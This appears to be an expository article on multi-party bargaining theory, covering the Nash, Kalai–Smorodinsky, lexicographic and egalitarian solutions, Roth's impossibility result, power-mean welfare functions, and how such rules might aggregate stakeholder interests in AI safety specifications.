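# Bargaining solutions with many parties

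## The bargaining problem and its three main solutions

A bargaining problem arises when several parties could all gain by agreeing but want different agreements. Examples include two firms dividing the profit of a joint venture and states negotiating a treaty. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for each problem, given what each party could gain and what each gets if the talks fail. The mathematician John Nash founded the theory in 1950 with a rule that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The best-known alternatives are the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from a 1975 paper by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, and the egalitarian solution, which Kalai analysed in 1977.

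The formulas for all three solutions make sense for any number of parties, but some properties that theorists have proved for two parties do not hold for three or more. This matters for AI safety because some proposals would apply a bargaining solution to the interests of whole populations.

Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that such a rule can be read in two ways. Nash meant it to describe what rational negotiators will do, so it should be judged by how well it fits real negotiations. Others treat it as a prescription, the answer a fair arbitrator would give. A rule that merges many people's interests into one formal document is a rule in this second sense.

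### From a negotiation to a set of utilities

Nash's method describes a negotiation by the utility each side gets from each possible outcome. In Kıbrıs's running example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union during accession. If they fail to agree, accession ends and each side gets a utility of 0. If an agreement on t is worth 1 − t to the Union and √t to the candidate, a tariff of 1/4 gives the utilities (0.75, 0.5), and every other tariff gives a different pair. The two sides can also agree to toss a coin between two tariffs, which gives each side the average of its utilities from those tariffs.

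The general case has n parties, each a person, group or institution whose interests enter the bargain. The feasible set contains all combinations of utilities that the parties could reach together, including through lotteries. The disagreement point lists the utilities they get if there is no agreement. Every other outcome needs unanimous consent, so any party can cause disagreement by refusing to sign. A party's gain, written g, is its utility minus its disagreement utility.

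The standard theory assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible, which the lotteries guarantee. It also assumes that the set is closed and bounded, so nobody can have infinite utility, and that at least one outcome gives every party a positive gain. Finally, it assumes free disposal, meaning that any party's utility can go down without affecting the others.

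A bargaining solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, so a dispute over tariffs and a dispute over a hospital budget get the same solution if they share both. This property is called welfarism, and all the rules below have it. Kıbrıs notes that it has drawn criticism.

### The three solutions

The Nash solution is the outcome that maximizes the product g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ, among outcomes that leave nobody below disagreement.

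The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses the ideal point, (a₁, …, aₙ), which lists each party's largest possible gain given that no other party falls below disagreement. The parties can rarely all reach their largest gains at once, since what is best for one usually leaves little for the rest. The solution gives every party the same fraction t of its own largest gain, with t as large as is feasible, so the outcome is (t·a₁, …, t·aₙ).

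The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. This also maximizes the smallest gain in the group, a criterion known as maximin.

The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of utilities, is a useful comparison. In its plain form it ignores the disagreement point and may leave a party worse off than with no deal, so the example below applies it only to outcomes where every party does at least as well as with no deal.

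### A worked example

Suppose two parties can reach any gains g₁ and g₂ that are at least zero and satisfy g₁ ≤ 1.5 and g₁ + 2g₂ ≤ 2. Along the slanted edge of this feasible set, where g₁ + 2g₂ = 2, each additional unit of gain for party 2 reduces party 1's gain by two units.

On that edge g₁ = 2 − 2g₂, so the product of the gains is (2 − 2g₂)·g₂, which is largest at g₂ = 0.5. The Nash solution is therefore (1, 0.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the ideal point (1.5, 1), because party 1 can gain at most 1.5 and party 2 can gain 1 if party 1 gets nothing. Putting (1.5t, t) on the edge gives 3.5t = 2, so each party gets about 57% of its largest possible gain. The egalitarian solution sets both gains to e, so 3e = 2 and each party gains 2/3. The utilitarian solution gives party 1 its maximum gain of 1.5, because party 1 receives twice whatever party 2 gives up, which increases the sum.

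| Rule | Party 1's gain | Party 2's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.857 | 0.571 | 1.429 | 0.490 |
| Egalitarian | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.444 |
| Utilitarian | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.375 |

All four outcomes lie on the same edge of the feasible set, where no party can gain without another losing. The rules differ only in which point on that edge they select.

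### The axioms

Theorists compare rules by their axioms. An axiom here is a property that a rule may or may not have. Kıbrıs stresses that an axiom can suit one application and not another.

An outcome is **Pareto optimal** if no party can gain without another losing. It is weakly Pareto optimal if the parties cannot all gain at once, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose the only limits on the parties' gains are g₁ ≤ 1 and g₂ ≤ 3. The egalitarian solution is (1, 1), which is only weakly Pareto optimal because party 2 could have 3 without party 1 losing anything. A refinement called leximin raises the smallest gain as far as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, so it selects (1, 3). The Nash solution is always Pareto optimal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is always Pareto optimal with two parties, but not always with three or more.

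**Symmetry.** If swapping the parties around leaves the problem unchanged, all of them get the same gain.

**Scale invariance** means that changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility does not change the outcome chosen. This is desirable because utilities in Nash's model represent only a party's preferences among outcomes and lotteries, and doubling every number represents the same preferences. In the worked example, doubling party 2's units makes the edge g₁ + g₂ = 2. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still pick the same real outcomes, but the egalitarian solution moves from (0.667, 0.667) to (1, 1), which is (1, 0.5) in the old units. The egalitarian solution therefore makes sense only if one party's units of utility can be compared with the other's.

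**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** requires that if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the chosen outcome, that outcome is still chosen. Without the cap on party 1 in the worked example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give (1, 0.5). Adding the cap rules out only outcomes that neither solution chose, so the Nash solution stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (0.857, 0.571) because party 1's largest possible gain drops from 2 to 1.5. Whether that drop should matter is disputed, and Kıbrıs prefers the neutral name "contraction independence" for the axiom.

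**Individual monotonicity** requires that if the feasible set grows, and the largest possible gain of every party but one stays the same, that one party must not end up with less. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed this in place of Nash's independence axiom, and the Nash solution violates it. Suppose that two parties can at first reach only (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and lotteries among these. The Nash solution is (0.8, 0.6). The feasible set then grows to the full set of the worked example. The ideal point is still (1.5, 1), but the Nash solution is now (1, 0.5), so party 2 ends up with less. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both parties gain slightly, from about (0.844, 0.563) to (0.857, 0.571).

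The egalitarian solution has a stronger property, which is that no party loses when the feasible set grows, even if the ideal point changes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks this property. Under it, lifting party 1's cap expands the feasible set but lowers party 2's payoff from 0.571 to 0.5.

### Nash's theorem

Nash proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies all of Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kıbrıs writes out the proof for two parties, but the theorem extends to n parties without change.

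Take any rule that has the four properties, and any problem. Scale invariance lets us choose units in which disagreement is worth 0 to everyone and each party gains exactly 1 at the Nash outcome. In these units, no feasible outcome has gains that sum to more than n. If one did, a small step from (1, …, 1) towards it would also be feasible, by convexity, and would raise the product of the gains, because close to (1, …, 1) the product changes at the same rate as the sum. This is impossible because the Nash outcome already maximizes the product.

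So the feasible set fits inside a larger symmetric set of outcomes whose gains sum to at most n. To keep this larger set bounded, every party's gain has the same lower limit. On the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (1, …, 1). Restricting the choice to the actual feasible set removes only outcomes that the rule did not choose, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it must still choose (1, …, 1), the Nash outcome. The proof works for any number of parties.

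Symmetry is the only axiom that requires equal treatment of the parties. Without it, the other three axioms allow a family of weighted Nash solutions. Each solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with each gain raised to a power pᵢ, that party's bargaining weight. The weights sum to 1, but the theorem does not determine their values.

For two parties, if individual monotonicity replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives in Nash's axioms, the only solution that satisfies them is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The egalitarian solution follows from weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, the stronger monotonicity property and a weaker form of scale invariance, which applies to changes in the zero points of utility scales but not in their units.

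### Whose interests a safety specification carries

One line of AI safety research could require a bargain among a very large number of parties. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

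The guarantee is only as good as the specification, which someone has to write. David Dalrymple, who launched a programme of this kind at the British research funding agency ARIA, gives an example in its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024): the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. People will disagree about what counts as harm and whether one in ten thousand is strict enough.

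The framework paper says little about who should settle such things. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Dalrymple and colleagues add that outsiders and regulators can audit and contest a concrete specification, and that checkable proofs would help parties coordinate when they do not trust each other, much as verification helped states ratify nuclear treaties. The main text gives no rule for combining conflicting interests.

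Dalrymple's earlier, less formal writings do. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which he wrote as davidad, includes a "bargaining solver" that calculates each stakeholder's utility from each policy the AI system might follow and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. The stakeholders would then decide, by something like a weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it. He has since marked that draft as largely outdated.

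His *A list of core AI safety problems*, published in August 2023, is more specific. It aims to come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", and proposes accepting differing specifications from all stakeholders and searching for a Nash solution. The disagreement point would be the "random dictator policy", under which one randomly chosen stakeholder decides everything.

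That choice of disagreement point changes the Nash solution even in the worked example. If party 1 would choose (1.5, 0) as dictator and party 2 would choose (0, 1), an even chance of each is worth (0.75, 0.5), and the Nash solution measured from there is (0.875, 0.5625) instead of (1, 0.5). The choice matters more with billions of parties. A commenter on the list objected that a few fanatics who would use their turn as dictator to have an AI torture everybody else could dominate the bargain, since the others would concede a great deal to avoid even a small chance of that.

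Bargaining theory takes the parties, their weights and their utilities as given, but such a plan would have to decide them. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be (countries, religions, companies, future generations), who would represent them, what weight each would carry, and how to measure their gains and losses. In an annex, Dalrymple concedes that the approach requires "saying something substantive" about who gets high bargaining power, and mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as candidates.

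ARIA treats the choice of rule as an open research question. Its *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (2024) offered £3.4 million for work on the programme's social and political side, and listed "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences among stakeholders as one of several topics. ARIA funded six teams under that heading, but later cancelled the programme's machine-learning area in a change of strategy.

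Developers already combine conflicting preferences on a large scale, without any explicit bargain. Language models learn from human judgments about which of two answers is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the judges disagree, the usual training method ranks answers by their Borda score under idealized conditions. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This voting rule uses neither a disagreement point nor any measure of how much each person gains.

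Explicit bargaining over AI systems has so far involved many fewer participants. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating an AI system's fairness settings, which designers almost always choose on their own.

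## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with three or more parties

Nash's theorem holds for any number of parties, but Kalai and Smorodinsky proved theirs only for two. In 1979 the economist Alvin Roth showed in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* that their theorem does not extend to three or more. With that many parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sometimes leaves some parties with less than they could have without making the others worse off. No rule then has all the properties that single out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two parties.

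### Roth's theorem

Roth's proof uses a weak form of individual monotonicity, which he calls restricted monotonicity. It requires that no party end up with less when the feasible set grows but the disagreement point and the ideal point stay the same. Any rule with individual monotonicity also has this property, because in that case individual monotonicity applies to every party.

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no rule is Pareto optimal, symmetric and restrictedly monotonic. The proof does not use scale invariance, so being able to compare different people's utilities would not remove the conflict.

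The proof compares two feasible sets, with disagreement worth 0 to everyone in both. The smaller set, S, consists of the disagreement point, the outcomes p = (0, 1, 1, …, 1) and q = (1, 0, 1, …, 1), and all lotteries among these three. Party 1 prefers q and party 2 prefers p, while parties 3 to n get 1 either way. The Pareto optimal outcomes in S are p, q and the lotteries between them, because any chance of disagreement makes some parties worse off and none better off. A Pareto optimal rule must therefore give party 3 a gain of 1.

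The larger set, T, contains every outcome in which each gain lies between 0 and 1 and the gains sum to at most n − 1. It includes S, because the gains at p and at q each sum to n − 1. T is symmetric across the parties, so a symmetric rule gives them equal gains, and Pareto optimality makes each gain (n − 1)/n.

Each party can gain at most 1 in either set, so both sets have the ideal point (1, …, 1). Under restricted monotonicity, no party's gain can then fall when the feasible set grows from S to T. But party 3's gain falls from 1 to (n − 1)/n, which is 2/3 with three parties.

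Party 3 keeps its full gain in S only because parties 1 and 2 would not benefit if it took less. In T they would benefit, so under a symmetric rule all parties share the loss from the conflict between parties 1 and 2.

### How two parties' conflict costs everyone else

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies restricted monotonicity and symmetry for any number of parties, so it must fail Pareto optimality for some problems, and S is one of them. A lottery with probability α of p and β of q gives party 1 a gain of β, party 2 a gain of α, and everyone else α + β. Since every party's largest possible gain is 1, the solution requires all these gains to be equal. This happens only if α and β are both 0, so the solution is disagreement, even though a coin toss between p and q would give every party a larger gain, (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1).

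The failure is this extreme because S lacks free disposal. Adding it expands S to all outcomes in which each gain is between 0 and 1 and g₁ + g₂ ≤ 1. Everyone then gets 1/2, the largest equal gain, but parties 3 to n could still each get 1 without anyone getting less.

Suppose that two neighbours in a population of a million dispute a strip of land, and each of the other 999,998 people is due a benefit that nobody opposes. If the dispute has the form above, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of the million people half of the most they could get. The total gain is 500,000, compared with 999,999 if the neighbours split the strip and everyone else receives the full benefit. Each bystander still loses half if more bystanders are added. If instead k people compete for a single unit, everyone gets 1/k. With many separate disputes of this kind, the one with the most competitors determines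 the fraction for everybody.

Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, give a three-party example in which this waste occurs with lotteries alone, without free disposal. Besides disagreement at (0, 0, 0), the parties can choose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1). Parties 2 and 3 cannot both get 1, but party 1 can get 1 whichever of them does. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The parties can reach it by tossing a coin between (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which leaves party 1 with nothing half of the time just to keep the fractions equal.

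The Nash solution avoids this. In S, with or without free disposal, it sets every other gain to 1 and maximizes g₁ × g₂, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1). *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson 2022) notes that adding free disposal never changes the Nash outcome. Leximin also gives (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1). It first raises the smallest gain to 1/2, the most that parties 1 and 2 can both have, and then raises the other gains to 1.

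| Rule | S without free disposal | S with free disposal | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0 for everyone | 1/2 for everyone | (n − 1)/n for everyone |
| Nash | (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1) | (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1) | (n − 1)/n for everyone |
| Leximin | (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1) | (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1) | (n − 1)/n for everyone |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, nobody loses in the move from S to T. Under the other two rules, parties 3 to n do.

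### When the waste cannot occur

With free disposal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is always weakly Pareto optimal. In the example, parties 1 and 2 cannot both gain, so no outcome makes everyone better off, and the solution is weakly Pareto optimal no matter how many other people could gain without making anyone else worse off. This waste disappears on feasible sets where every weakly Pareto optimal outcome is also Pareto optimal. On such sets, whenever one party could gain without hurting the others, some other feasible outcome would make everyone better off. This holds when the parties can freely transfer money to one another, because whoever gains can share the gain.

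This condition is unnecessary with two parties. If party 2 can gain without party 1 losing at a weakly Pareto optimal outcome, party 1 must already have its largest possible gain. Otherwise, a lottery between that improvement and an outcome better for party 1 could benefit both. But if party 1 has 100% of its largest gain, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives party 2 100% of its own, so party 2 cannot gain more.

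Some machine-learning problems meet the condition. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat population groups that share one predictive model as parties to a bargain. A group's gain is the reduction in its prediction error compared with a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. Each group gets some fraction of its largest possible gain, and they choose the model that maximizes the smallest of these fractions. In their data on incomes in North Dakota, with age as the only predictor, the largest possible gain is about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. A standard method that compares the groups in absolute units gave non-white workers 82% of their largest possible gain and left white workers worse off than the baseline. Maximizing the smallest fraction gave each group 57%.

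With three or more groups, this criterion can allow several outcomes, some of them wasteful. Han and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the loss function, which measures prediction error, is strictly convex and any average of two permitted models is also permitted. Suppose that model B is better than model A for one group and no worse for any other. Because the loss function is strictly convex, each group's error under the average of the two models is lower than the average of its errors under A and B. Every group therefore does better than under A, so A is not even weakly Pareto optimal. Han and colleagues caution that strict convexity may fail in models with more parameters than the data can determine.

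The proof works because every group uses the same model, so an adjustment can spread one group's advantage to all the others. People in a large population usually aren't linked in this way. For example, if a bystander can gain without making anyone else worse off, that gain doesn't help two neighbours who want the same land unless the bystander can pay them.

### The lexicographic version

The best-known repair compares fractions, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does, but does not require them to be equal. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, rescales each party's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and the party's largest possible gain is worth 1, then applies leximin to the rescaled gains. The result is the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

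Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, describes a procedure for finding the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It raises all parties' fractions of their maximum gains together until the boundary of the feasible set stops some of the parties. It then fixes those parties' gains and continues to raise the rest until nobody can gain any more. Each round fixes at least one party's gain, so n parties need at most n rounds.

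Suppose five parties can each gain at most 1, with g₁ + g₂ ≤ 1 and g₃ + g₄ ≤ 1.5. All five gains rise together to 1/2, where parties 1 and 2 have to stop. Parties 3 and 4 continue to 3/4, and party 5 reaches 1. The outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1), whereas the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stops at 1/2 for everyone.

Imai's solution is Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but only when the ideal point stays the same as the feasible set shrinks. By Roth's theorem it cannot also satisfy restricted monotonicity, so Imai uses a weaker form of individual monotonicity. He proves that his solution is the only one with all five properties.

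In Imai's form of the axiom, a party must not lose when the feasible set grows if the combinations of gains available to the other parties stay the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky's original axiom required only that each other party's largest gain stay the same. With two parties these conditions are equivalent, because there is only one other party. With three or more, Imai's condition is harder to meet, so the axiom applies in fewer cases. It does not apply to party 3 in Roth's example, because the move from S to T changes what parties 1 and 2 can have together. In S their gains sum to at most 1, while in T they can both have 1.

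Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, shows that individual monotonicity is a much stronger axiom when it takes into account outcomes that leave some party worse off than under disagreement. Chen uses this stronger form to characterize the leximin solution.

In Roth's example, each of parties 3 to n loses only 1/n under the lexicographic solution, which is negligible in a large population. But a party can lose much more in other cases. If the feasible set grows from S, with free disposal, to all outcomes where g₁ + g₂ + g₃ ≤ 2 and no gain exceeds 1, party 3 falls from 1 to 2/3 however many parties there are. For groups that share a predictive model, this means a richer class of models can worsen one group's predictions, even if the best model for each group taken separately is no better than before.

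Such losses are limited. Given free disposal, the lexicographic solution gives every party at least the fraction that the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give, and that fraction cannot fall when the feasible set grows around an unchanged ideal point. A party can therefore lose only what it has above that fraction. This is a strong reason to prefer the lexicographic solution, since the party would never have had the extra gain under the ordinary one. But the lexicographic solution removes only waste, and a single party whose interests truly conflict with everyone else's can still halve everyone's gain at an efficient outcome.

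### Unequal weights

The lexicographic solution also has weighted versions, in which the fractions rise at different speeds. If party 1 has weight 2 and everyone else has weight 1, party 1's fraction rises twice as fast as the others, and the solution in S is (2/3, 1/3, 1, …, 1). The weights change the split between parties 1 and 2 but do not reduce what the other parties get.

Juan Dubra defined weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions for two parties in 2001. Driesen's *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (2012) developed a class of rules for any number of parties that includes both Dubra's and Imai's as special cases. In the 2016 paper, Driesen drops the requirement of equal treatment, arguing that real negotiating procedures often favour some parties. The other axioms then determine only the first round of the step-by-step procedure. To determine the later rounds, Driesen adds a limited form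 of consistency, concerning what two parties would agree to if they bargained again with everyone else's gains fixed.

Roth's conflict remains even if a rule treats the parties unequally. García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2015) prove in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that with three or more parties, no rule is both Pareto optimal and restrictedly monotonic.

A variation on Roth's construction shows why. For each pair of parties, take a version of S, with free disposal, in which those two are in conflict. Pareto optimality gives everyone outside the pair a gain of 1. The set T contains all these versions and has the same ideal point. With three or more parties, everyone is outside at least one pair, so by restricted monotonicity everyone must also gain 1 in T. This is impossible, because the gains would sum to n and gains in T sum to at most n − 1.

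### Accepting the waste, and the arbitrator's choice

The alternative is to keep the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and accept some waste. In *Stagnation proofness in n-agent bargaining problems*, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2017) write that when the feasible set grows and the ideal point does not change, either every party's gain increases or none changes. They interpret this as full solidarity. The solution is also population monotonic, meaning that no existing party benefits when a newcomer must share the same opportunities.

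The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also avoids a problem called stagnation. Under the egalitarian solution, once one party has its largest possible gain, no expansion that leaves the ideal point unchanged can help anyone. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this can't happen until every party has reached its largest gain. But this guarantees only that some expansion would help. The solution can still leave 999,998 people with half of what they could already have.

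Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, argues that an arbitrator has no compelling rule when there are more than two parties. The argument starts from two ideas of fairness. The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain, while the equal-loss solution leaves every party the same amount short of its own largest possible gain. As a compromise, Rachmilevitch requires that each party get at least the smaller of the two amounts these rules would give it, and calls this minimal equity.

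In the two-party worked example with ideal point (1.5, 1), the egalitarian solution is (0.667, 0.667) and the equal-loss solution is (1, 0.5). Minimal equity therefore requires at least 0.667 for party 1 and 0.5 for party 2, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome of (0.857, 0.571) satisfies both. Rachmilevitch proves that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always satisfies minimal equity for two parties, and claims that no scale-invariant rule always does for three or more.

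The second claim is mistaken. Rachmilevitch only sketches the proof and omits the example it depends on, in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates minimal equity. No such example exists if the problem has an equal-loss outcome. Let aᵢ be party i's largest possible gain, and t the fraction of its largest gain that each party gets under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Let e be each party's gain in the equal-gain outcome, and c the amount by which each party falls short of its largest gain in the equal-loss outcome. If party i got less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than in either of these outcomes, then e would be more than t·aᵢ and c would be less than (1 − t)·aᵢ. A lottery that gives the equal-gain outcome with probability 1 − t and the equal-loss outcome with probability t would then give any party j an expected gain of (1 − t)·e + t·(aⱼ − c), which is more than t·aⱼ. Every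 party would do better than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is impossible because that solution is weakly Pareto optimal.

The lexicographic version gives each party at least as much as the ordinary solution does, so it also satisfies minimal equity. The arbitrator therefore has at least two scale-invariant rules to choose from. The ordinary solution can waste gains, while the lexicographic version can leave some parties worse off when opportunities grow.

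## The Nash product as a sum of logarithms

The Nash solution compares percentage changes in the parties' gains, rather than fractions of their largest possible gains as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. This is easiest to see when the Nash product is written as a sum of logarithms.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The outcome that maximizes g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ therefore also maximizes log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ. Dividing the sum by n does not change which outcome is best, so the Nash solution maximizes the average log gain. Exponentiating that average gives the geometric mean of the gains, the nth root of their product, which has the same units as the gains.

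The product is convenient for two parties but not for large populations. If a million parties each gain 0.5, the product of their gains is a decimal point followed by about 301,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit, which an ordinary computer program rounds to zero. The geometric mean is 0.5, and if everyone's gain rises by 1%, the mean rises to 0.505.

The average log gain depends only on what share of the population has each gain. If half the parties gain 1 and half gain 0.25, the geometric mean is 0.5, however many parties there are. Theorists sometimes model a very large population as a continuum, in which each person is a vanishingly small share. A product over a continuum has no obvious meaning, but the average log gain becomes the integral ∫ log g(x) dμ(x), where μ measures shares of the population.

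Unequal bargaining weights that sum to 1 can replace the 1/n given to each party. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) uses such weights to represent group sizes, so splitting a group into subgroups with equal utility leaves the total unchanged. Cousins also warns that estimates of the geometric mean from samples can be unstable.

### The weight of a small gain

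If a party's gain g rises by a small amount d, log g rises by about d/g, so the party's marginal weight in the sum is 1/g. A tiny benefit to a party with a gain of 0.01 therefore counts 100 times as much as the same benefit to a party with a gain of 1.

The weight falls as the gain grows. Once the first party's gain reaches 0.1, its weight is only ten times the second party's. Doubling a gain always adds the same amount to the sum, so raising one party's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much as raising another's from 1 to 2.

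In the worked example with two parties, party 1 loses two units for every unit that party 2 gains. At the Nash solution, (1, 0.5), party 1 has a weight of 1 and party 2 a weight of 2. The weighted loss and gain cancel, so there is no reason to move in either direction.

The same reasoning gives a test for any number of parties. Let g be the Nash outcome and h any other feasible outcome. A small step from g towards h changes the average log gain in proportion to

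(1/n) × [(h₁ − g₁)/g₁ + … + (hₙ − gₙ)/gₙ],

which is the average percentage change in the parties' gains. If this were positive, the step would improve on g, and it would be feasible because the feasible set is convex. So no feasible change from the Nash outcome has a positive average percentage effect.

An outcome that passes this test must also be the Nash solution. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of a party's gain never rises by more than the percentage change in that gain. If the average percentage change is zero or negative, the average logarithm cannot rise.

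In a move from (1, 0.5) to the egalitarian outcome (0.667, 0.667), party 1 loses 33% and party 2 gains 33%, for an average change of zero. In the reverse move, party 1 gains 50% and party 2 loses 25%, for an average gain of 12.5%, so the egalitarian outcome fails the test.

For a large population, this limits how many parties could have done much better. No feasible alternative that keeps everyone at or above their disagreement payoff can double the gains of more than half the parties, or multiply the gains of more than a tenth of them by ten, because the average percentage change in gains would then be positive.

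### Between the sum and the minimum

The geometric mean belongs to a family called the power means. For a number q other than zero, the power mean of the gains is

[(g₁^q + … + gₙ^q)/n]^(1/q).

With q = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which the utilitarian rule maximizes. As q falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the smallest gain. The formula is undefined at q = 0, but the power mean approaches the geometric mean as q approaches zero, because g^q is then close to 1 + q log g.

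A party's marginal weight is proportional to g^(q−1), so a lower q gives relatively more weight to parties with small gains. The table shows the results of applying five members of the family to the worked example.

| q | What the rule maximizes | Weight at a gain of 0.01, relative to a gain of 1 | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum (utilitarian) | 1 | (1.5, 0.25) |
| 0.5 | Sum of square roots | 10 | (1.333, 0.333) |
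| 0 | Sum of logarithms (Nash) | 100 | (1, 0.5) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 10,000 | (0.828, 0.586) |
| −∞ | Smallest gain (egalitarian) | No upper limit | (0.667, 0.667) |

The Nash rule (q = 0) is a compromise between the sum and the minimum, but that is not enough reason to choose it over other values of q. A square-root rule is also a compromise between the two, and the range of q, from 1 to minus infinity, has no midpoint. Writers on fair division often recommend the Nash rule on this ground. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a sweet spot between the sum and the minimum.

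### Which assumptions single out the logarithm

Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* derives the family from assumptions about how to rank lists of utilities. The ranking must be continuous, treat people alike and place a list higher when anyone gains. People whose utility is the same under two options must not affect how those options are ranked, which means the ranking can be expressed as a sum of separate terms, one for each person. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same factor must not change the ranking, which restricts those terms to powers and logarithms. A transfer that narrows the gap between two people without changing their total must not lower a list's rank, which rules out powers above 1.

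That leaves every q ≤ 1. Of these, only the logarithm satisfies scale invariance, which covers a change in one party's units alone. Multiplying one party's gains by c adds the constant log c to that party's term in every outcome, so comparisons between outcomes stay the same. With any other power, it multiplies the party's term by c^q, which gives that party more or less influence than before. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) lists separate axioms for a common change of scale and for individual changes.

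The choice of q therefore depends on which comparisons between people are meaningful. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) summarizes the classic results. If units are comparable between people but zero points are not, only the sum can be used. If people share both a unit and a true zero, so that one person can be three times as satisfied as another, the whole family can be used. If neither units nor zero points are comparable, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and the only remaining rankings follow one person's preferences.

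The disagreement point can resolve the last case because it gives each party a meaningful zero without comparing the parties. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) shows this for traffic control, where each traveller has a reservation cost and the planner ranks outcomes by how far costs fall below it. If the planner cannot compare different travellers' costs, only the Nash ranking satisfies the study's axioms. If costs have a common unit such as money, the planner can again use the wider family.

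Berdoz and Wattenhofer define what it would take for an AI system to govern well. They call an agent aligned if it always maximizes society's expected future welfare, measured by a power mean, with later welfare discounted. They prove that if a model of how society responds to decisions is accurate enough, some computable policy comes close to this standard. They leave the exponent q open, so two systems could both count as aligned while treating the worst-off people very differently.

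The best-known axioms for the logarithm itself come from Kaneko and Nakamura's *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). Their theorem is about ranking all outcomes, rather than choosing one from a feasible set as in Nash's theorem. They assume a state called the origin, which is among the worst possible for everyone, and measure each person's gain from there. The ranking must be continuous, agree with unanimous preferences and not depend on people's names. How it orders two outcomes must depend only on people's preferences among those two, the origin and lotteries over them. Only the ranking by the product of gains satisfies these axioms.

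With two people, the gains (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good if it does not matter who receives which gain. Measuring the second person's gains in units a hundred times smaller does not change the outcomes themselves, so (2, 100) and (1, 200) must also be equally good. Starting from (1, 100), doubling either person's gain is therefore equally good. The same holds for any starting point and any factor, so only the product of the gains matters.

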